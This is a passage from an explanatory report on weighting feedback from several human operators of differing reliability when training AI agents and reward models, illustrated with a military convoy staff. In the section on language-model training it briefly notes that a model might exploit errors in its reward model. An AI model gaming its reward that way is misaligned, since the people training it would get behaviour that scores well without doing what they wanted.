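The newcomer's log-odds weight is then 1.01, compared with 0.41 from the raw score. Shrinkage matters even more after a perfect start. Five right answers out of five would give a raw reliability of 1 and an infinite weight, so the newcomer would overrule the whole staff. With the prior, the estimate is 0.87 and the weight is 1.87. The prior has less effect as the record grows, and 60 right answers out of 100 give an estimate of 0.62.

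Simpson (2014), in the thesis *Combined Decision Making with Multiple Agents*, proposes learning the prior on an operator's reliability from the people already in the pool, but leaves this as future work. For a staff, it makes sense to keep separate averages by post and by kind of question.

A reliability estimate that starts from a strong prior changes slowly. *VGGSounder* (2025), which presents a test set for models that process sound and video, combined labels from crowd workers with labels from its own experts, who had no record in the crowd system. It gave each expert the equivalent of 50 correct answers in advance. An expert who then got five of the next ten questions wrong would still score about 0.92. This may be fine for colleagues whose work the team has already checked, but it would be dangerous for an unknown operator filling a gap.

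### Records that go out of date

Stored reliability estimates also become outdated. Suppose an officer was right on 90 of 100 questions, then becomes exhausted, and their reliability drops to 0.6. After 20 more answers, 12 of them right, the full record still gives 102/120, or 0.85. If the system instead cuts the weight of all earlier answers by 5% whenever a new one arrives, the estimate falls to about 0.71. However, this discounting makes the estimate noisier when the officer's reliability hasn't changed.

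A more flexible approach starts from Bayesian classifier combination, which uses the same confusion matrices as Dawid-Skene but keeps a probability distribution over every row of each matrix. The distributions start from imaginary counts, like the eight and two above, and the method adds real answers to these counts as they come in. The method can skip anyone who didn't answer, so the arithmetic still works when the group changes.

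*Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (Simpson, Roberts and colleagues, 2012) extended this so that a person's matrix can change. The method works with the log-odds of each possible answer. Before each new answer, it slightly increases the uncertainty in these log-odds, because they may have drifted by a small random amount. The new answer then shifts the estimate up or down, and shifts it more when the uncertainty is large. After this forward pass through the record, a backward pass uses later answers to correct earlier estimates. The estimate for a decision that has to be made now uses only the forward pass, because there are no later answers yet.

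The size of the assumed movement grows when a person's answers become less predictable, so the method discounts older evidence faster when someone seems to be getting worse.

The method suits a military staff badly because its steps count answers rather than days. An officer who returns after six months away gets nearly the same estimate, with nearly the same confidence, as if they had been gone for a few minutes. A system for a real headquarters would also need to increase the uncertainty of its estimates as time passes.

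Simpson tested the method on 15 simulated operators answering 1,000 questions, 25 of which came with the right answer. At any moment an operator was either informative, with an accuracy of about 85%, or guessing. Three began informative and twelve began guessing. In two of the three experiments, operators then changed state 15 times, either suddenly or gradually over 100 questions. Each score is the chance that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

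| Method | No changes | Sudden changes | Gradual changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all answers | 0.843 | 0.887 | 0.918 |
| Bayesian combination, fixed reliabilities | 1.000 | 0.853 | 0.911 |
| Bayesian combination, changing reliabilities | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.999 |

After sudden changes in operators' reliability, the method with fixed reliabilities did worse than weighting everyone equally, because its weights were out of date. The version that updated its reliabilities was quick to detect when an operator began to guess, but slow to detect when one improved. That is probably safer, although it makes less use of operators who learn fast.

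### Tests with citizen scientists

The tests with real people come from Galaxy Zoo Supernovae, a project where volunteers judged whether telescope images showed an exploding star. Their answers gave each image a score of −1 (very unlikely), 1 (possibly) or 3 (very likely). Astronomers separately determined the correct answers by analysing the light in detail.

Simpson, Roberts and colleagues first reported results in *Bayesian Combination of Multiple, Imperfect Classifiers*, using 963 images and 1,705 volunteers. On the scale used in the table above, Bayesian combination scored 0.984, a majority vote 0.781 and a weighted majority 0.738. Simpson's thesis repeated the comparison with 1,421 images and 2,726 volunteers, who averaged about eight answers each. Bayesian combination fell to 0.824, still well ahead of taking the average score (0.672) or a majority vote (0.633). The first test had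 favoured images that many experienced volunteers had seen, which may explain part of the drop.

Confusion matrices seem to matter here because the volunteers differed in style as well as skill. Simpson and colleagues found five groups of several hundred volunteers each. One group answered "not a supernova" to almost everything. A volunteer who always gave that answer would be right on 77% of images in the larger dataset, so a single reliability score would make them look useful. Their confusion matrix shows that they give the same answer whatever the image contains, so their answers carry no weight.

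These results, from real people with short records, are encouraging, but they don't test learning without an answer key. In the thesis, Simpson split the images into ten parts and each time gave the method the true answers for nine of them. A staff that never finds out which route was better has no true answers to give the method.

Evidence that tracking drift improves decisions is weaker still. On the real data, letting reliabilities change raised the score from 0.824 to 0.837, and from 0.897 to 0.900 on smaller sets with equal numbers of each image type. Both gains are smaller than the typical variation between test runs. The volunteers did appear to change, some steadily and others abruptly. Many altered their behaviour after the first few images, but no pattern was common to all. Simpson couldn't determine why, partly because the project may have changed its website in the meantime.

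### When people share their mistakes

Methods that learn from agreement can seriously overrate people who copy each other. Suppose the engineer is left with the two watch officers, who sit at the same screen and always give the same answer. Their covariance with each other is 1, and each has a covariance of 0.12 with the engineer. The formula for three people gives each watch officer a value of √(1 × 0.12 / 0.12) = 1, which means never wrong. The engineer's value is 0.12, a reliability of 0.56. The true reliabilities are 0.6 for each watch officer and 0.8 for the engineer, so the system's ranking is reversed.

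Simpson found the same effect in a simulation with five operators by adding up to six exact copies of one of them. The copies agreed with each other and so often formed the majority, which made them look reliable and anyone who disagreed look unreliable. The score of one version of Bayesian combination fell from about 0.98 to about 0.8, no better than a typical operator alone. Another version, which approximates the calculation differently, stayed at about 0.97, so the damage depends on the algorithm as well as the operators.

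The spectral method can ignore a coordinated bloc only if the bloc is weak. Parisi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the method gives no weight to a bloc following a target unrelated to the truth if the bloc is weaker than the honest members combined. The strength of the honest members is the sum of their (2p−1)² values. The bloc's strength is the same sum, but with p measuring how closely each member follows the shared target. The three specialists on the convoy staff have a combined strength of 1.16. Two watch officers who copy the same worthless source perfectly have a strength of 2, so they would determine the result. In simulations with 100 members, though, the method was still almost perfect with a bloc of 20.

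A fourth person makes copying easier to detect. If four people make independent errors, splitting them into two pairs and multiplying the two pairs' covariances gives the same number for every split. With the intelligence officer, the engineer and the two copying watch officers, one split gives 0.48 and the others give 0.019, so the errors are clearly not independent. A staff that shrinks from four to three can still estimate reliability, but it can no longer use this test to check whether the estimates are meaningful, because it needs all three remaining covariances to estimate the three unknowns.

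Recent work on shared errors mostly concerns language models used as judges. It is relevant here if a staff adds AI advisers to replace missing people. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine such models provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

Several new methods try to model the dependence directly. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) adds terms for the links between pairs of judges and needs no answer key. *JABER* (2026) describes another method, CARE, which separates the quality of an answer from factors that sway several judges at once. A staff of five has ten pairs, and its members may never answer enough of the same questions for a system to estimate ten links well. The Ising paper warns that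 a rival method based on links between judges can need a lot of data and fail when the questions change.

Using the software's own recommendations as an answer key brings the problem back, because it rewards officers for sharing the software's errors. An engineer who correctly overruled the software would be given less weight each time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it makes the same mistake. It also underrates models that are better than itself. The test questions therefore need answers from a source that neither the staff nor the software relies on, such as a later inspection of the bridge.

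## How does a learning agent train on feedback from several people?

A learning agent makes a series of decisions and improves with practice. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually chooses the actions that bring more reward more often. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An agent that plans convoy routes might practise in a simulator, choosing a road at each junction while the staff comment on its choices.

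The staff's feedback can enter this process at two points. In policy shaping, an approval or objection directly changes the probability that the agent takes an action. In reward learning, the system fits a reward model to the feedback, and the agent trains on the model's scores.

Policy shaping can keep a separate tally of each operator's comments. If the system later revises its estimate of someone's reliability, it can reweight their old comments. But a comment on one junction has no effect at the next. A reward model can extend people's judgements to situations that nobody commented on, even after those people have left. However, once the system has trained the model on combined answers, it has to retrain it to remove or reweight one operator's share.

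### Approvals and objections as odds

In 2013, Griffith and colleagues introduced Advise, a policy-shaping method in which a single operator marks the agent's actions as right or wrong. Advise must be given the operator's reliability beforehand. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) extended the method to several operators of unknown reliability.

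For each situation, the system counts operator n's approvals of action a and subtracts the objections, which gives a net count Δₙ(a). With pₙ as the operator's reliability, the score of action a is the product, over all operators, of

pₙ^Δₙ(a) × (1 − pₙ)^Sₙ(a),

where Sₙ(a) is the sum of the operator's net counts for all the other actions. Dividing each score by the total turns the scores into probabilities.

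Suppose the agent can take either the bridge or the valley, and the engineer, whose reliability is 0.8, has given the bridge two net approvals. The bridge scores 0.8² = 0.64 and the valley 0.2² = 0.04, so the odds on the bridge are 16 to 1. A watch officer with a reliability of 0.6 then objects to the bridge once. This multiplies the bridge's score by 1/0.6 and the valley's by 1/0.4, which cuts the odds to about 10.7 to 1. Each net approval from a person with reliability p multiplies the odds by p/(1−p), as a vote does under the log-odds rule.

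An operator who has not commented has a net count of zero for every action. Any number to the power of zero is one, so this operator multiplies every score by one and changes nothing. Absent operators therefore need no special handling, and approvals from someone who has left stay in the tally. This is correct only if silence carries no information. If the engineer speaks up only when something looks wrong, their silence is mild approval while they are watching but means nothing if they have lost contact.

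The system then multiplies the result by the agent's own policy. If the agent has learned from practice runs to give the bridge a probability of 20%, its odds are 1 to 4. The staff's comments raise them to about 2.7 to 1, or 73%.

One weakness is that the product treats repeated comments from the same person as independent evidence. Ten net approvals from the engineer would produce odds of over a million to one. But an engineer who relies on an outdated inspection report will make the same mistake all ten times.

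### Rating operators against the agent's own experience

To estimate reliability, Yamagata and colleagues use the agent's experience as a rough answer key. For each action the agent takes, the system calculates the probability P that it was the best one, using both the agent's policy and the operator's comments. The operator's estimated reliability for that action is then

(P × approvals + (1 − P) × objections) / (approvals + objections).

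If P is 0.9, an operator with eight approvals and two objections gets a reliability of (7.2 + 0.2) / 10 = 0.74. The system alternates between updating P and the reliability, much like the Dawid-Skene loop, and then blends the result into a running average for that operator.

New results get more weight in this average when the operator has commented often on the situation and when the agent has learned to expect large rewards or penalties there. The system keeps a measure of confidence in the running average and multiplies it by a forgetting factor of 0.98 at each update so that old evidence fades. If all new results are equally trustworthy, the weight of the latest one settles at about 2%, and each result loses half its weight after about 35 updates.

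The forgetting applies to the reliability estimate but not to the comments. The formula applies an operator's current reliability to everything they have ever contributed. If tiredness lowers the engineer's reliability from 0.9 to 0.6, the odds from two old net approvals drop from 81:1 to 2.25:1, even though the engineer was fresh when giving them. Storing each comment with the reliability estimate from that time would avoid this.

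The system compares each operator with the agent's experience rather than with other operators, so it can rate someone working alone. Methods that rely on agreement between operators need at least three people. However, the agent needs a reward from its environment that reflects what the staff want. A simulator can provide this reward, but a real headquarters rarely can.

Yamagata and colleagues tested the method on a Pac-Man game with a five-by-five board. The agent earned 500 points for clearing the board, lost 500 if a ghost caught it, gained 10 for each pellet and lost 1 for each step. Eight simulated operators had reliabilities spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9, and each commented about 20% of the time. A program that had already mastered the game supplied the correct judgements, and the simulation added errors at random. On average over 200 training runs of 2,000 games each, the agent learned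 faster than both an agent without feedback and one that assumed every operator had a reliability of 0.8. All eight reliability estimates converged on the true values.

Assuming a reliability of 0.8 for everyone did a lot of harm because some operators were usually wrong. An approval from someone who is right 20% of the time should divide the odds by 4, but the system would multiply them by 4. In runs with a single operator, one with a reliability of 0.2 was about as useful as one with a reliability of 0.8 once the system had learned that operator's reliability.

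The test gives some support to treating silence as neutral, since the simulated operators were silent most of the time. But none of them left for good, and their reliability never changed, so the test didn't show whether the forgetting factor can track such a change. The method also keeps only one average per operator, which is a poor fit for operators who are reliable only in some situations. Yamagata and colleagues suggest separate estimates for different groups of situations as a later step.

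### Asking again when trust is low

*MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) addresses the case where the agent gets no useful reward from its environment. Operators judge whether each action was the best available, and the system combines their judgements into a reward for the agent.

The system measures trust in each operator as

(right + 1) / (right + wrong + 2),

where "right" and "wrong" are running totals of evidence for and against them. A newcomer starts at 0.5. To combine answers, the system blends Bayes' rule with a simpler vote that adds up the trust scores on each side. At first it relies on the simpler vote, because Bayes' rule can go badly wrong when the trust scores are poor, and it moves towards Bayes' rule as evidence builds up. Its confidence is the difference between the probabilities of the two answers. Operators on the winning side gain that amount of "right" evidence,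 and the others gain the same amount of "wrong" evidence.

The system stores the answers for each action. When the agent faces the same choice again, the system recalculates its confidence using the latest trust scores and asks again with a probability of 1 minus that confidence, so most repeat questions are about the least trusted answers. Once the trust scores are well established, a single approval from someone with a trust score of 0.6 gives a confidence of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the system asks again 80% of the time. For someone with a score of 0.9, it asks again 20% of the time. If two operators with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 agree, it asks again only about 5% of the time.

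With only one operator left, this safeguard fails because that person's answer always wins, so every answer counts as evidence that they are right. Under the paper's formulas, a newcomer working alone reaches a trust score of 0.90 after ten answers, even if all ten were guesses. The system then becomes more confident and asks fewer questions. An established operator's trust score would also rise if it started above 0.5, but more slowly. A simple remedy would be to freeze the trust scores whenever fewer than three people are answering.

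Guo and colleagues tested the combination rule on 1,000 questions with 50 simulated operators, each of whom had a 10% chance of answering each question. Each question got five answers on average, and roughly one in nine got two or fewer. The blended rule was usually the most accurate, and voting did slightly better only when all the operators were equally reliable and were right less than 75% of the time. The differences between the blended rule and the other methods were statistically clear in 487 of 900 comparisons.

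In a second test, an agent learned to cross a ten-by-ten grid without falling off a cliff, using feedback from five simulated operators. When their average reliability was between 0.55 and 0.9, asking again selectively produced better routes than never asking again. It also did better than asking after every action, which took about ten times as many questions. With an average reliability of 0.7, five operators brought the agent about 90% of the way to the best solution, compared with around 70% for a single operator. No group lost operators during training, so this comparison doesn't show how the agent would cope if some left.

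Asking again works well in these tests partly because a simulated operator gives a fresh random answer each time. A real engineer who has misread a report will probably repeat the mistake, so it would be better to ask someone else.

Guo's *Multi-Advisor Dynamic Decision Making* (2023) extends the method to choose advisers by weighing their cost against the value of a correct decision. Guo's thesis, *Multi-Advisor Sequential Decision-Making Without Ground Truth* (2023), extends it to more than two options. The thesis also reports that right-or-wrong feedback trained agents better than rankings, ratings on a scale or estimates of how good a situation was.

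### A reward model from a crowd

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, take the reward-learning route. They work at the US Army Research Laboratory. Their system repeats four steps:

1. The agent practises, and the system selects pairs of short clips of its behaviour, favouring pairs on which several versions of the reward model disagree.
2. Every operator picks the better clip in each pair.
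3. The spectral method, which infers reliability from patterns of agreement, combines their picks into one label per pair.
4. The system updates the reward model to fit these labels, and the agent trains on its scores.

The agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so new clips keep appearing and the system can correct the reward model where it has become misleading. But this requires the operators to remain available throughout training.

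The experiments used simulated operators that followed the usual β formula, with β between 0.1 and 10. Some also made slips or gave slightly too much weight to the end of a clip. Most had error rates between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% an earlier study measured in people.

Chhan and colleagues generated 100 random crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 members for a task in which a simulated robot learns to walk. The spectral labels were more accurate than majority labels in about 90% of the crowds. The gain was mostly between 0 and 4 percentage points at all three sizes, and was larger when members differed more in reliability. The spectral labels were also more accurate than the best member's labels in nearly all the crowds.

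To see whether better labels produced better agents, they then trained agents on labels from two crowds of 15 in three tasks: a two-legged walker, a four-legged walker and a running robot. In the first crowd, the spectral labels were about 4 points more accurate. Agents trained on them earned more reward in all three tasks, and in the two walking tasks they came close to agents trained on perfect labels. In the second crowd, the two kinds of labels were about equally accurate, and the agents differed little. The averages cover only six of each method's ten runs, because they exclude the two best and two worst.

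Chhan and colleagues suggest that small gains in label accuracy compound, because a better reward model produces better behaviour, which gives the operators more useful clips to compare. The results fit this explanation, although the experiments don't isolate the effect.

The main obstacle for a shrinking staff is that every member must label every pair. If each person can be reached 80% of the time, independently of the others, all members of a crowd of seven are available only 21% of the time, and all members of a crowd of fifteen only 4%. The smallest crowd tested was also larger than the convoy staff of five. The paper's revised version, which cites work from 2025, still lists incomplete feedback and a study with real people as future work.

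### Finding a minority in the crowd

The weights the spectral method gives to operators can also show that some operators want something different. Chhan and colleagues tested this with a simulated hopping robot and 15 simulated operators. Eleven preferred clips in which the robot moved forward quickly, and four preferred clips in which it jumped high. After 25,000 training steps, the weights separated the two groups at about zero.

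After 100,000 steps the separation had disappeared, although the operators' aims had not changed. By then, the clips in which the robot moved fastest tended to be the ones in which it also jumped highest, so both groups picked the same clips. The method can therefore detect conflicting aims only when they lead to different choices. If every route is either both fast and safe or neither, the logistics officer and the intelligence officer will agree. Their different priorities will show only when a route is fast but dangerous.

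A larger test used 150 simulated operators, split into groups of 110 and 40. A standard clustering method found the two groups at 25,000 steps without being given the number of groups in advance. When the system combined each group's answers separately, the labels had an error of about 1% for the minority and 0% for the majority, so it could have trained an accurate reward model for each group.

This works much less well with a staff of five, where a minority may be one person. An unusual weight could come from poor judgement or from a different aim, and there is no second dissenter to compare it with. A negative weight also turns that person's vote into evidence for the opposite option, which is a mistake if they have a different aim. The method assumes that the majority's aim is the right target, but whose aims should count is a separate question.

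### Sending each question to a specialist

Crowd-PrefRL sends every question to every person. When people's time is short, it may be better to send each question to one suitable person. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) measured how much this choice can matter.

They created four synthetic operators, each with a high β for comparisons in one area and a low β elsewhere. They then used PEBBLE, an existing reward-learning program, to train agents on two tasks, making a simulated figure walk and balancing a pole on a cart. The table gives the average final score over five runs, with the standard deviation. "Disputed" clips are those on which several versions of the reward model disagree.

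| Who answers | Clips compared | Walking | Balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random operator | Disputed | 259 ± 186 | 396 ± 338 |
| Best operator for each question | Disputed | 890 ± 95 | 756 ± 334 |
| Best operator for each question | Similar | 950 ± 21 | 580 ± 262 |
| Best operator for each question | Mix of both | 939 ± 71 | 794 ± 196 |

Choosing the best operator more than tripled the score on the walking task. On the balancing task, the scores vary so much that five runs are too few to be sure of the gain. The algorithm was given the best operator for each question, information that Daniels-Koch and Freedman point out a system working with real people would not have. The results therefore show how much perfect knowledge of expertise could improve scores, not how much a system could improve them by estimating expertise.

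They tried similar clips because some questions involve more than one specialism. If one route crosses a weak bridge and another risks an ambush, the engineer can judge the bridge and the intelligence officer can judge the ambush, but neither is an expert at comparing the two. If each of them answers questions only about their own area, the reward model never learns how the two risks compare, so somebody has to answer the mixed question, even if they do it less reliably.

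The experiment kept all four operators throughout, so it doesn't measure how much the agent loses when a specialist leaves.

### Hidden utility bandits

Asking a question also takes time that the agent could spend acting. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) models this trade-off as a hidden utility bandit. In an ordinary bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, and sees the reward from each choice. In the hidden version, each arm produces a random item, and the agent sees the item but not its value. At every step, the agent either pulls an arm and receives this unseen value, or asks an operator to compare two items. Each operator has a known β and a known cost per question. The agent aims to earn as much as possible, with earlier rewards counting more.

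Their example is a system that recommends conferences to a student. Application papers are worth 8 to the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1, but the system doesn't know these values. One conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, for an average of 6.6. Another has 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers, for an average of 5.6. If application papers were worth only 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better. The system therefore has to find out whether application papers are worth 3 more than benchmark papers or only 1 more.

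The most accurate professor, with a β of 50, will practically always prefer the application paper, whether the gap is 3 or 1, so the system learns which type is better but not by how much. A professor with a β of 0.5 would choose it 82% of the time if the gap is 3 and 62% of the time if it is 1. People make more mistakes when the options are close, so the rate of mistakes indicates the size of the gap. About 25 answers from the second professor would usually be enough to tell a gap of 3 from a gap of 1.

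Too much noise, though, makes the answers nearly useless again. Freedman and colleagues are right in principle that the example's professor with a β of 0.01 can sometimes be more informative than the one with a β of 50. But this professor would choose the application paper 50.75% of the time in one case and 50.25% in the other, and it would take roughly 40,000 answers to distinguish that difference from chance.

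Barnett and colleagues (2023) showed the same effect over the course of training. They simulated 21 operators with β values from 0 to 4 and asked 100 questions about restaurants. Choosing the operator whose answer would most improve the estimate worked better than always asking the most accurate one. It was best to ask an operator with a high β at first, to learn which restaurant was better, and one with a lower β later, to learn how much better it was.

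This only works if the system knows β, because it can't distinguish β from the size of the gap using choices alone. It also relies on the formula's assumption that mistakes become more common as the options get closer. Mistakes an officer makes because of tiredness or a faulty map give no information about the size of the gap.

Freedman and colleagues' solution, Active Teacher Selection, keeps a probability for each possible set of values and simulates many future sequences of actions before each step. This lets it decide when to ask and whom. Across 20 versions of the conference problem, it earned more reward than methods that asked questions on a fixed schedule and then stopped learning. A version that could choose when to ask but had to ask a randomly chosen professor usually failed to find the best conference.

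The comparison with fixed schedules is less impressive than it looks, because those methods learned only from the professor with a β of 0.01. That professor is right less than 52% of the time, even for the largest gap in the example. A fixed schedule with a better professor would have been a fairer test.

The paper also gives a way to estimate β by asking everyone about the same pair of items. Since the gap between the items is the same for everyone, the ratio of two people's log-odds equals the ratio of their β values. If the engineer picks the better item 80% of the time and a watch officer picks it 60% of the time, the engineer's β is about 3.4 times as high. In simulation, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25, which is quite large on a scale where the better operator's β is set to 1. The method also needs repeated answers to the same question,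 and real people may remember what they said last time.

If an operator leaves, the planner loses one possible action but keeps what it has learned from that person's answers. But it assumes that every operator will always be available, so a known departure doesn't make it question the engineer any sooner. All the experiments in Freedman and colleagues' paper, revised in 2026, are still simulations.

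### Annotators in language-model training

Reward learning is now a standard part of training large language models. Liu and colleagues describe the usual process in their 2026 survey. Developers first train a model on examples of good answers, then fit a reward model to annotators' comparisons, and finally use reinforcement learning to raise the scores that the reward model gives the first model's answers. A penalty keeps the trained model close to its earlier behaviour, because the model might otherwise exploit errors in the reward model.

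Most developers collect the comparisons in one batch, so an annotator who leaves afterwards doesn't interrupt training. But nobody is available to correct the reward model when the language model starts producing unfamiliar answers. Freedman and colleagues point out that three influential projects treated all their annotators as one person, even though annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

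Shirali and colleagues proved in 2025 that no single β can represent a mixture of annotators with different β values. Suppose half the annotators have a β of 3 and the other half guess. When one answer is better by 1 point, annotators pick it 72.6% of the time. When it is better by 2 points, they pick it only 74.9% of the time. Fitting a single β to everyone would make the second gap look about 12% larger than the first, when it is twice as large. Collecting more data from the same mixture wouldn't fix this error.

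A reward model can account for differences in reliability by using each annotator's own β in the formula for their choices, which changes how much each choice influences training. If the model scores two answers equally, a choice by an annotator with a β of 3 pushes the scores apart three times as strongly as a choice by one with a β of 1. If the model favours the wrong answer by 1 point, the more reliable annotator's correction is nearly four times as strong. Annotators who guess at random have a β of 0, so their choices have no influence, and people who didn't answer add nothing.

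The β values are hard to estimate. A language model's annotators often see different questions, so there may be too little overlap to estimate their reliability from how often they agree. Freedman and colleagues warn that the estimates could reflect seniority, education or cultural background, in which case a system that selects its annotators would consult some groups too rarely. Their selection method relies on a small table of possible values, and they leave extending it to neural-network reward models for future work.

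Chhan and colleagues also note that public datasets of human preferences rarely include both annotator identifiers and several people's answers to the same question. Without both, nobody can later work out which annotators were reliable or give less weight to those who were guessing. A staff that trains its own system should therefore record from the start who gave each answer.

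## What if operators disagree because of their roles?

Operators with different roles may disagree without anyone being mistaken, because they have different knowledge, goals or authority. Reliability weights alone don't separate these disagreements from errors, so a system needs other ways to handle them.

### Counting votes and pooling evidence

Suppose the engineer and the two watch officers have to choose the convoy's route, and the two routes are at first equally likely to be the better one. The likelihood ratio measures how strong a piece of evidence is. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if one route is better, divided by the probability of seeing it if the other is. Each watch officer has seen a report that slightly favours Route A, with a ratio of 1.5. The engineer has just read a bridge inspection report that favours Route B, with a ratio of 10.

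Route A wins a simple vote by two to one. If the three reports are independent, the pooled odds on Route B are 10 / (1.5 × 1.5), or about 4.4 to 1, a probability of 82%. The results differ because a simple vote ignores how strongly each report favors its route.

Log-odds weights only partly fix this. The engineer's usual reliability of 0.8 multiplies the odds by 4, so the weighted vote favours Route B, but only by 1.8 to 1. The margin is small because the weight reflects the engineer's average answer, and this answer rests on much better evidence than average. If two more watch officers had similar weak reports for Route A, the weighted vote would switch to A, while the pooled evidence would still favour B by about 2 to 1.

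If the engineer is absent, the watch officers' agreement puts the odds on Route A at 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. Their answers would be the same if no inspection report existed, so the system can detect that the engineer's information is missing only if it has a separate record that questions about bridges normally go to an engineer.

Votes can also count the same evidence several times. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people who must decide whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each person leans towards "guilty", although together they know three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones.

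Suppose each fact has a likelihood ratio of 2. Each person then has odds of 2 to 1 for guilt. A system that treats the three opinions as independent multiplies these odds and gets 8 to 1 for guilt, but counting each fact once gives 2 to 1 for innocence. If one person leaves without passing on their fact, the pooled evidence is evenly balanced, and if two leave, it favours guilt by 2 to 1. Everyone present would vote "guilty" at every stage, even though the pooled evidence shifts from favouring innocence to favouring guilt.

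A system can avoid much of this by collecting operators' reasons along with their answers. It needs to record what each operator has seen and where that information came from, so that it can count a shared report only once and keep a report that only one operator had after that operator leaves.

### Hidden profiles

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether people combine what they separately know when they talk. They had 57 groups of four students each choose one of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight attractive attributes and the other two had four each. In some groups, every member read everything. In others, each member saw only two of A's eight, although the group as a whole had all of them. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, meaning that the best option becomes clear only when people put their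 separate information together.

Groups whose members had read everything chose candidate A 83% of the time. Groups whose information was divided among members tended to choose whichever candidate most members had preferred at the start, and discussion tended to preserve their distorted views of the candidates.

Stasser and Titus explain this partly by probability. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 40% chance of mentioning it. A fact that all five officers know will come up 92% of the time, while one that only the engineer knows will come up 40%. People are also more likely to remember and mention facts that support what they already prefer.

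Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups with all the information in common, according to a meta-analysis of 65 studies cited in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Larger groups talked for longer and spent more of that time on what everybody knew. *Zoom and its Discontents* reports that clinical teams were more likely to misdiagnose cases with hidden profiles. In Winquist and Larson (1998), *Information pooling*, groups of three judged which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much of the unshared information they discussed.

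*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) provides more recent evidence from people. In one task, four people choose where to evacuate to. One knows that the water level in the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Across three such tasks, people chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start.

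The river and dam example also shows a limit of multiplying likelihood ratios. Either fact alone is mildly worrying, but together they rule out the bridge. If the person who knows about the dam leaves without mentioning it, the fact about the river loses most of its value. No weight on a person's vote can represent this dependence between facts, so the system would have to combine the facts themselves.

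Li and colleagues tested remedies on groups of four language-model agents. With free discussion, agents running on GPT-4.1, an older model, were right 3.7% of the time on 18 tasks. Requiring every agent to disclose everything in the first round raised this to 92.6%. A lighter procedure reached 80%. In each of two rounds, every agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. A "secretary" agent that only summarised what others had said raised accuracy to just 24%, because it couldn't summarise facts nobody had mentioned.

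The lighter procedure would be easy to try in a headquarters, but this experiment doesn't show that it would work as well with officers. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that one remedy tried on human groups, appointing a devil's advocate, improved decisions but also caused more personal conflict, which may make the chosen plan harder to carry out.

Staff rotation can also make it harder for a group to share what its members know. *Group composition and decision making* (Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale) compared groups trying to identify a suspect. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups in which at least two members knew each other did best when the clues were divided among members. A staff full of new arrivals may therefore be worst at sharing private knowledge, which is also the knowledge most likely to leave with the people they replaced. *When Do Institutions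 Beat Intelligence?* (2026) notes that groups coordinate better when members know who has which expertise. A system could keep a directory of this expertise and ask each officer for private facts before the discussion starts and before that officer rotates out.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Pooling works when people are trying to answer the same factual question. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that this is only one of three things annotators might be doing when they judge a language model's answers. The same distinction applies to a staff of operators.

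On the first reading, operators stand in for the system's designers and try to answer as the designers would. The designers can overrule them freely. On the second, operators provide evidence about a fact or about what some community thinks. On the third, operators have authority, so others have a reason to follow their decision because of who made it, even if they think it is mistaken.

Each reading justifies a different way of combining answers. The last column of the table applies Coyne's scheme to a shrinking staff.

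| An operator's answer is | How to combine answers | What a departure costs |
|---|---|---|
| An extension of the designer's or commander's judgement | Settle on one answer and treat disagreement as noise | Little, if someone else knows what the designer or commander wants |
| Evidence about a fact | Use a majority or weighted vote, as in Condorcet's theorem | Accuracy, especially if nobody else knows the subject |
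| Evidence about what a group thinks | Keep the share of people who gave each answer | The remaining people may no longer represent the group |
| An exercise of authority | Use a rule that people can accept as fair; majority rule is the usual starting point | The right to decide, until someone else legitimately holds it |

Coyne finds all three readings in published work on language models. He finds extension in the work of the OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. They wrote in 2022 that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and one of their criteria for rejecting annotators was agreeing with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which Coyne reads as evidence. In jury learning, the developer chooses which groups of people should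 determine the result, and in what proportions, which treats those groups as authorities.

Developers contradict themselves if they claim that a panel has independent authority but remove members who disagree with the developers. It is more consistent to treat a panel's feedback as both evidence and authoritative. For example, people accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because of how courts select jurors.

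In Coyne's view, annotators gain authority only as a representative group whose decisions the designers have agreed to respect. If only two members of a representative panel of a hundred remained, they would therefore no longer have that authority. A commander's authority comes from appointment, so one person can hold all of it.

An officer can also fill several roles in a single conversation. The logistics officer's estimate of travel time is evidence, and the system should weigh it by the officer's track record. If the same officer has the right to allocate fuel, the system should follow that allocation regardless of that record.

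### The social-choice case and its critics

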